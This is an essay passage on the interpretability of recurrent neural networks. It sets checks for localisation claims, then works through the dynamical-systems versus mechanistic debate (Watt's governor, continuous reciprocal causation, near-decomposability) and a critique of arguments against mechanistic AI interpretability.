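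Similar circuits in several networks, such as the retrained Sokoban agents, may reflect what ordinary training favours rather than what the task requires. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to train new networks while penalising activity that resembles that of earlier ones. The resulting networks solved familiar tasks without the usual fixed points, by storing information in activity that kept changing. Some did better than the usual solutions on difficult inputs unlike the training data. Feedforward networks can also learn different solutions to the same task, and none of these results shows that feedback increases this variation.

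### Checks for a localisation claim

Before relying on a claim that a recurrent network performs a function in a particular place, researchers should carry out these checks:

1. Specify the component, direction or time steps, along with the length of the intervention and the replacement value. Try at least one other replacement value, and report any change in the result.
2. Use gradient scores only to choose candidates, and match them to the planned intervention. Then measure the effects directly.
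3. Look for leaks. The circuit should contain a path from input to output through the time steps. Keep the replacement values fixed and change the input. If the output stays the same when it should change, the replacement values may have supplied the answer.
4. Test both necessity and sufficiency, keeping only the connections that the search selected. The measure should penalise responses that are too strong as well as too weak, and random sets of the same size should do clearly worse.
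5. Ablate possible backups together, for long enough to prevent the network from repairing the damage.
6. Compare the state at each step with states from normal runs, including combinations of units as well as their individual ranges. Then test the circuit on new inputs and longer sequences.
7. Repeat the search on fresh data. Before treating two circuits as separate mechanisms, test each on the inputs used to find the other.
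8. Repeat the analysis in several independently trained networks. If only one network is available, as is usual with large language models, limit the claim to that network.

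## The dynamical-systems case against functional decomposition

The checks for a localisation claim all depend on the assumption that a network with feedback can have parts with functions of their own. In the 1990s, several philosophers of cognitive science disputed that assumption, arguing that minds are dynamical systems whose parts influence one another too continuously to have separate functions. They were writing about brains and bodies, but their argument is about feedback in general, so it also applies to recurrent networks.

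Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, distinguishes the steps that the argument threatens. Structural decomposition divides a system into parts, and functional decomposition divides its behaviour into simpler operations. Localisation then shows which part performs which operation. Critics of this procedure often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- researchers can't find suitable parts;
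- the parts have no stable functions;
- the parts don't explain the behaviour, even if their functions are stable.

### Watt's governor

Tim van Gelder's 1995 paper *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* gives the best-known example. A steam engine has to turn at a steady speed while its pressure and workload vary. A computer could manage this by repeatedly measuring the speed, comparing it with the target, calculating a correction and adjusting the valve. James Watt instead used a spindle geared to the engine's flywheel, with two hinged arms that carried metal balls. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage closes the valve, and as it slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

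One equation describes the arms. If $\theta$ is their angle from the spindle and $\omega$ is the engine's speed, then

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\cos\theta\sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\frac{d\theta}{dt},$$

where $n$ is the gear ratio, $g$ is gravity, $l$ is the length of the arms and $r$ is the friction at the hinges. A second equation gives the change in engine speed, which depends on $\theta$ because the arms move the valve. Each variable therefore helps to determine how the other changes. Van Gelder's argument runs roughly as follows:

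1. A part has a job of its own only if it performs a separate step, taking a result from one part and passing a new result to the next.
2. The arms and the engine perform no such steps, because each affects the other at every moment.
3. The governor nevertheless keeps the engine at a steady speed.
4. Therefore, a system can do something useful without dividing the task among its parts, and cognition may work in the same way.

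Van Gelder (1998) turned this possibility into a general hypothesis in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, which contrasts the view that cognitive agents are dynamical systems with the view that they are digital computers.

In *Dynamics and Decomposition*, Bechtel (1997) rejects the first premise. The valve controls how much steam drives the flywheel, and the arms turn the flywheel's speed into a position that the linkage can use. Explaining why the engine needs arms requires describing this job. Bechtel agrees that the parts' jobs don't match the steps of the imagined computer program, and he warns against deciding in advance what the sub-tasks must be. The same caution applies to induction in Mamba, which patching between layers had missed.

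Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, also argues that dynamicists are wrong to think they can do without internal states that stand in for something else. In the governor, the arm angle is the obvious candidate for a stand-in for engine speed. When the arms are at rest relative to the spindle, the equation gives

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{l\,(n\omega)^2}.$$

If a centrifugal governor has arms half a metre long, they settle at an angle of about 38° when the spindle turns at 5 radians per second and about 57° when it turns at 6. If the engine suddenly speeds the spindle up from 5 to 6, the arms start at 38° and pass through angles that normally correspond to other speeds on the way to 57°. The angle therefore indicates the speed reliably only when the speed changes slowly. A probe trained on the settled states of a recurrent network could fail during transitions for the same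 reason.

An engineer can measure what each part of the governor does, even though the parts work in a feedback loop. The engineer could turn the spindle with a separate motor and record the arm angle at each speed, then clamp the arms at each angle and record the engine's speed. The two curves would cross at the speed where the engine can run steadily, but they wouldn't show whether it would settle there. Some governed engines "hunted", repeatedly speeding up and slowing down. Whether an engine does this depends on its friction, inertia and linkage together, so its stability is a property of the whole loop and can't be assigned to one part.

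### Continuous reciprocal causation

Andy Clark gave the argument a more general form in his 1997 book *Being There*. He used the term continuous reciprocal causation for cases in which each part of a system is always both affecting the others and responding to them. Many philosophers took this to rule out mechanistic explanation, for these reasons:

1. To explain a system by its parts, researchers have to say what each part contributes, and that contribution has to be reasonably stable.
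2. Under continuous reciprocal causation, what a part does depends at every moment on what the other parts are doing, which depends in turn on that part.
3. Therefore, the more continuous reciprocal causation a system contains, the harder it is to explain by its parts.

The conclusion is a matter of degree. Michael Wheeler wrote in 2005 that it becomes progressively harder to give parts distinct roles and to explain behaviour through a small number of subsystems. Clark did not reject mechanistic explanation altogether. In *The Dynamical Challenge* (1997), he calls the dynamical arguments important but warns that the two sides can easily talk at cross-purposes.

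Zednik replies that researchers have already explained systems of this kind in terms of their parts. His main example is a simulated agent that Randall Beer analysed in 2003. The agent moves left and right to catch circles and avoid diamonds, which fall towards it one at a time. A recurrent network of 14 neurons controls the agent. Seven neurons sense the object, five connect to one another, and two drive movement. An evolutionary algorithm set the network's weights. The agent scans from side to side before catching or avoiding the object, and each movement changes what it senses, which changes its next movement.

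Beer treated the network and its environment as two coupled systems. For every position of the object relative to the agent, he worked out the velocity that the agent would settle into if its sensory input stayed constant, which gave a map of where the network tends to push the agent towards the object or away from it. He then drew the agent's actual paths on the map. A path reverses if it stays long enough in a region that pushes the other way, and overshoots if it crosses the region too quickly. The map also predicts the effects of interventions. For example, shrinking its central region made the agent avoid objects more often, and enlarging that region made the agent catch them more often.

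The method resembles clamping the governor's arms. Researchers cut the loop, measure how one side responds to a fixed input, and use the result to explain how the closed loop behaves. The example shows that an explanation can assign a role to each of two systems even when each affects the other.

Beer's analysis is weaker evidence about parts inside the network. Beer also drew a map for each of four neurons in the middle group, and their sum came close to the map for the whole network. The fifth neuron seemed to play no significant role. But each map shows a neuron's contribution only after the network has settled, so the maps divide up the result of the neurons' interaction without showing how the neurons influence one another before then. The clearest division in the analysis is between the network and its surroundings, a boundary that was already known. Zednik also accepts that it is unclear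 how well Beer's methods would work on larger and more realistic systems.

### Explanations that mention no parts

Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein argued in *After the Philosophy of Mind* (2008) that some behaviour can be explained well without assigning functions to parts. They reasoned that decomposition and localisation require parts that researchers can describe separately, but that a brain, body and environment can form one coupled system without such parts. They added that a dynamical model can still predict what this system would do in untested conditions. They don't claim that all explanation in cognitive science is like this. Zednik describes their position as pluralist, with different kinds of explanation for different phenomena.

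They illustrate the approach with an adaptation of the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model, which describes people moving both index fingers rhythmically. At low speeds, people can keep up either of two patterns, with the fingers moving inwards and outwards together or moving in parallel like windscreen wipers. At high speeds only the first pattern is stable. If $\phi$ is the difference between the fingers' positions in their cycles, the model is

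$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi,$$

where $b/a$ falls as the movement gets faster. Near the windscreen-wiper pattern, at $\phi = 180°$, a small deviation $\delta$ changes at the rate $(a - 4b)\,\delta$. The deviation shrinks if $b/a$ is above 0.25 and grows if it is below, so the pattern breaks down at a predictable speed. The model also correctly implies that people who have switched to the other pattern won't switch back when they slow down.

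David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a dynamical model whose equation has no terms for muscles or neurons describes a behaviour without explaining it. On their view, a model explains only to the extent that its variables correspond to parts, activities and organisation in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Successful prediction isn't enough for them, because an equation can predict when a pattern will break down without showing what makes the equation true. In *Structure and Application of Dynamical Models in Cognitive Science* (2014), Lamb and Chemero challenge the underlying assumption that a successful explanation has to describe discrete, decomposable components.

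David Barack takes a position between these two. He accepts that dynamical models in neuroscience explain cognition, but argues that they describe dynamical systems, which are distinct from mechanisms. On his view, a model without mechanistic detail can be a complete description of a dynamical system that neurons implement, rather than an unfinished description of a mechanism.

Artificial networks make part of this dispute easier to settle. When a low-dimensional equation predicts a recurrent network's behaviour, a researcher can often calculate the equation's variable from the hidden state, change it, and check whether the rest of the computation follows the equation. Finding what such a variable corresponds to in a person may take decades. The memory that sentiment networks hold along a direction passed a test of this kind, since its properties follow from the networks' own weights. Kaplan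 and Craver could count the direction as a part, and Barack could call it a variable of a dynamical system. They would predict the same results from the same interventions, so they would then disagree mostly about what to call a "mechanism".

Whether a variable has to correspond to components still affects what a researcher should do next. If it does, an account of the direction is incomplete until it shows which units and connections maintain it. If a dynamical-systems description can be the whole explanation, that work is optional, though a researcher who wants to repair or remove the behaviour will usually need to do it anyway.

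### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) offers a way to measure how far a system resists division. Simon imagined a building with well-insulated outer walls, less well-insulated walls between its rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within a room soon reach nearly the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. His argument has two premises:

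1. Many complex systems consist of groups whose members interact much more strongly with one another than with anything outside the group.
2. In such a system, each group behaves almost independently over short periods, and over long periods it responds only to the other groups' overall state, not to their details.

Researchers can therefore study the groups separately and then study how they interact. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson built on this idea in *Discovering Complexity* (1993), a study of how scientists find mechanisms. They describe decomposition and localisation as strategies that assume a system is at least roughly divisible, and they recognise that this assumption can be wrong.

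Two linear units are enough to show what the assumption involves. Each unit keeps a fraction $s$ of its own value at every step and receives a fraction $c$ of the other's:

$$a_t = s\,a_{t-1} + c\,b_{t-1}, \qquad b_t = c\,a_{t-1} + s\,b_{t-1}.$$

If $a$ starts at 1 and $b$ at 0, then after $t$ steps

$$a_t = \tfrac12\big[(s+c)^t + (s-c)^t\big], \qquad b_t = \tfrac12\big[(s+c)^t - (s-c)^t\big].$$

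| | $s = 0.9$, $c = 0.01$ | $s = 0.5$, $c = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ after 5 steps | 0.591 and 0.033 | 0.295 and 0.295 |
| $a$ and $b$ after 50 steps | 0.0060 and 0.0030 | 0.0026 and 0.0026 |
| $a$ after 5 steps, with $b$ held at zero | 0.590 | 0.031 |

With weak coupling, the signal is almost entirely in the first unit after five steps, and holding the second unit at zero makes hardly any difference. After fifty steps, the second unit holds about half as much as the first. With strong coupling, the two units hold practically equal amounts after five steps, and holding the second at zero removes almost 90% of what the first would have held. Both networks have the same diagram, with every possible connection present. The degree of localisation therefore depends on the timescale as well as the weights.

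Whether weak coupling keeps information in one unit depends on how long the information has to last. In the weakly coupled pair, less than 1% of the original signal remains by the time it has spread noticeably. With $s = 0.99$ and $c = 0.01$, the coupling is just as weak, but the total never fades. After five steps the units hold 0.95 and 0.05, and after 200 steps they hold 0.51 and 0.49. Weak connections can therefore spread a long-lasting memory across units, while a short-lived one fades before it spreads much. The state entries within one Mamba channel do not mix in this way because their update matrix is diagonal, so $c$ is exactly zero. They can still influence one another indirectly through later layers and tokens.

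A system may be divisible into groups of units even when it isn't divisible into single units. Take four units in two pairs. At each step, each unit keeps 0.5 of its own value, receives 0.4 of its partner's, and receives 0.005 of the value of each unit in the other pair. If one unit starts at 1 and the rest at 0, then after five steps it and its partner hold about 0.296 each, while the units in the other pair hold about 0.016 each. The signal has spread across both units of the first pair, which together hold 95% of what remains. This pattern, also found in Simon's building, is one reason why a failed search for important units doesn't rule out important groups.

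Simon's reason for expecting near-decomposability doesn't carry over to trained networks. He argued that evolution builds complex systems from simpler ones that are already stable, leaving the boundaries between the simpler systems in place. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts all of a network's weights together. The architecture may impose some boundaries, as Mamba's diagonal matrices do, and training may produce others, but researchers have to find out whether a particular network is nearly decomposable.

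### Testing the claims on artificial networks

Artificial networks are much better for testing the three claims than brains or steam engines, because researchers can read and set every variable, repeat a run exactly, and cut any connection.

Researchers have found suitable parts in some networks with feedback, including the six neurons that start transitions in Torre and colleagues' network and the Sokoban agent's path channels, so the claim that they can't is false in general. It may still hold for particular networks. Dhawan's search of the fly vision model found no small set of connections that worked when every other connection was silent, but it is unclear whether no such set exists or the search missed it.

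Guy van Orden and colleagues made a related criticism of how researchers look for parts. Psychologists often infer that two abilities depend on separate mechanisms if one injury impairs only the first ability and another impairs only the second. Bechtel agrees that this inference is unsafe, because David Plaut and colleagues reproduced the pattern in 1996 by damaging single connectionist networks. Two ablations with different effects therefore don't show that a recurrent network has two separate pathways. Bechtel adds that such a network can produce the pattern because its parts do different work. The two points are compatible because parts can specialise without being isolated.

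He also cites a 1991 experiment in which Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto trained three small networks together, with a fourth that selected which of them would respond. The task was to report either where a letter was or which letter it was. The researchers did not assign these two tasks to particular networks, but after training, a network without hidden units handled location and one with hidden units handled identification. This shows that training can divide up a task, but the three networks were feedforward and separate from the start, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a fully connected recurrent network would develop a similar division.

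Dense connections alone don't show whether a network can be divided into parts with distinct functions. In the macaque's visual system, which Bechtel uses as an example, about a third of the possible connections between 32 regions exist, and most run in both directions. Yet the regions seem to specialise in things such as colour, shape or movement. The evidence for this came mostly from recordings and brain imaging, which show what a region responds to but not what it contributes. In an artificial network, researchers can test what a part contributes by intervening on it.

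Testing whether parts have stable functions requires distinguishing their functions from their effects. A trained network's weights are fixed, so each unit always applies the same rule to its inputs, but its effect on the rest of the network may vary. For example, the effect of an input pulse in the three-value memory network depends on what is already stored, but the pulse's function, to set one of the values, stays the same. Clark's second premise is true of effects in almost any network with feedback, but it doesn't follow that functions change too.

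A better test is to make the same change to a component in many contexts and see whether one rule predicts all the results. A path channel in the Sokoban agent does well because its meaning hardly changes with context. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model does worse because its two states seem to have different roles on Sudoku and on mazes, so a label that fits one puzzle would mislead on the other. The number of conditions in the rule also needs a limit, because a component that requires a new exception for every context has no function worth naming.

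Whether a network's parts explain its behaviour depends on whether the explanation includes the connections between them. In the two-unit network with $s = 0.9$ and $c = 0.2$, each unit alone would lose 10% of its value per step. When the units are connected, their sum grows by 10% per step, because $s + c = 1.1$. Growth is not the function of either unit. A list of what each unit does alone would predict decay, but adding the connections to the list predicts the growth exactly.

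Biologists have explained the fruit fly's daily clock in a similar way. Zednik recounts that the gene *per* produces a protein that suppresses the gene's own activity. Laboratory work identified the parts and the feedback between them. Albert Goldbeter's 1995 mathematical model then showed that this loop would produce steady oscillations that do not die away. The explanation still depends on knowing the parts, even though no single part keeps the time.

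The dynamicists are right that a list of parts and their functions can leave behaviour unexplained. Researchers who ignored timing, for example, couldn't explain the Sokoban agent's preference for short routes. Mechanists accept this point, since the definition that Zednik takes from Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen says that a mechanism works through its parts, their operations and their organisation. This supports studying the loop, but researchers still need to study the parts because their weights determine what the loop does.

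### Whether unrolling answers the argument

Unrolling a recurrent network seems to remove reciprocal causation, because each copy of a unit affects only later copies. For most artificial networks the unrolled description is accurate, because the network does compute each step from the one before. Van Gelder's description of two quantities that determine each other at every instant fits a steam engine better than it fits a program running on a chip.

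In a network that updates in steps, researchers can change a unit at one step and trace the effects through later steps. This answers the version of the dynamical-systems argument in which continuous, simultaneous influence makes causes impossible to separate.

Unrolling the two-unit network over time removes the loops from its graph, but when the coupling is strong, explaining the output requires a long list of small contributions. Over five steps, there are 16 routes from the first unit at the start to the same unit at the end, because the signal can be in either unit at each of the four steps in between. With weak coupling, the route that never leaves the first unit carries 0.590 of the final 0.591, so describing that route is enough to explain the result. With strong coupling, it carries only 0.031 of 0.295, and ten of the routes through the second unit carry 0.02 each.

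Unrolling therefore makes causal claims about a recurrent network well defined, but it does not make the network easier to decompose. Whether a short description exists still depends on the strength of the coupling, the length of the sequence and the choice of components. In the strongly coupled network, describing the state by the sum and difference of the two units, as with the earlier two-unit memory, would reduce the 16 routes to one for each variable. Linear networks like this one usually have such variables, but a nonlinear network may have them only in some regions of the state space, or not at all.

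### A feedback loop written as a cascade

*Algebraic Emergence of Effective Theories in Canonical Recurrent Motifs* (Dehghani, 2026), a recent preprint, appears to report a very large overhead from removing feedback. It starts from a theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which implies that any machine with a finite number of states can be reproduced by a one-way chain of simpler machines, where information never passes back up the chain. Unlike an unrolled graph, which covers a sequence of fixed length, the chain has to work for every possible input sequence.

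Dehghani modelled two circuits that neuroscientists consider common in the brain. In the selection circuit, two groups of neurons compete and a shared inhibitory signal helps suppress the loser. The normalisation circuit scales a response by the overall level of activity. The first has eight states and the second four, giving 32 joint states. When the selection circuit controlled the normalisation circuit, the one-way chain allowed $5.78 \times 10^{21}$ combinations of values, and computing a single element of it exhausted 14 gigabytes of memory. Dehghani attributes this growth to flattening a highly recurrent, two-way loop into a one-way chain.

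The preprint's equations don't support that explanation. In this system, the selection circuit updates first, and its new state sets the input to the normalisation circuit. The normalisation circuit doesn't affect the selection circuit, so there is no two-way loop between them to flatten. The versions in which the circuits do influence each other needed chains of only seven or eight components, compared with 92 for the one-way system. But that comparison isn't a fair test of feedback, because the two-way versions received no external input and so had far fewer possible behaviours. The figure of 92 also counts combinations that the chain could represent, most of which the 32-state machine never uses, and another construction might need fewer components.

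The preprint's main result is that coupling creates a cycle that belongs to neither circuit, but a causal test localises the cycle to the selection circuit, which the normalisation circuit follows. If the same two inputs repeat, the system alternates between two joint states, and both circuits change each time. According to the equations, the selection circuit alternates in exactly the same way on its own. Setting the normalisation circuit to any of its other states doesn't disturb this alternation, and the normalisation circuit is back in step within three repetitions. A pattern that spans two components can therefore have its cause in one of them, which is easy to miss in an analysis that describes only the joint states.

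### The complex-systems critique of interpretability

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a more recent objection that doesn't depend on feedback. It argues that AI models are complex systems, with huge numbers of weakly interacting components, and that scientists don't usually explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and psychologists don't add up the contributions of single neurons. It concludes that researchers should begin with higher-level properties and scale back the search for neurons and circuits.

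Its most distinctive argument is that an advanced model can't be compressed into a short explanation without leaving things out. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model wouldn't have needed to be so large. The details a short explanation omits will probably include the unusual cases in which safety problems tend to arise.

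This is a strong argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but circuit research usually tries to explain one behaviour at a time. The account of how Mamba binds neighbouring tokens is short and doesn't claim to cover the model's other abilities. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because researchers normally test a circuit on uniform prompts. The commentary cites a 2023 study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. In that study, months of work identified the components for one task, but they performed worse when the format changed slightly.

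The commentary also cites several interpretability methods that raised hopes and then disappointed, including sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind made these a lower priority in March 2025 after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Some of the examples are less relevant to circuits. Saliency maps, for instance, highlight the parts of an input that matter to a decision but don't show what each component does. None of the examples involves recurrence, so any failure of decomposition they show is not due to feedback.

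Bechtel's history of brain research suggests a different way to interpret such failures. In 1861, Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to a single brain area. In 1874, Carl Wernicke divided language into several tasks in different areas, and later researchers added feedback between them. Bechtel thinks a simple first localisation is useful because new evidence can show clearly where it is wrong. This is a fair defence of research that makes definite claims and corrects them. It is less convincing if researchers respond to every failure by proposing smaller or more numerous parts, because no result could then count against decomposition.

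Other philosophers have defended mechanistic interpretability directly. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), argue that piecemeal explanations of AI systems don't show how the systems work as a whole, and that safety requires understanding this. They recommend the coordinated strategies that life scientists use to discover mechanisms. These strategies have succeeded on living things, which are complex and full of feedback, and this is evidence that complexity alone doesn't make them useless. It doesn't guarantee that they will work on a model with billions of weights.

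As an alternative, AI Frontiers recommends representation engineering, which identifies patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them to change a model's behaviour. The commentary's author has worked on this method, so isn't a neutral judge of its promise. The method also still relies on decomposition, because assigning honesty or harmfulness to such a pattern localises it to a direction in activation space.

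The commentary argues for studying high-level patterns because models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that studying single components reveals little. The name-completion results in Mamba only partly support this, because the model tolerated the loss of many layers but not of layer 39. A model can tolerate many ablations and still depend on a few components, which researchers can identify only by testing components separately.
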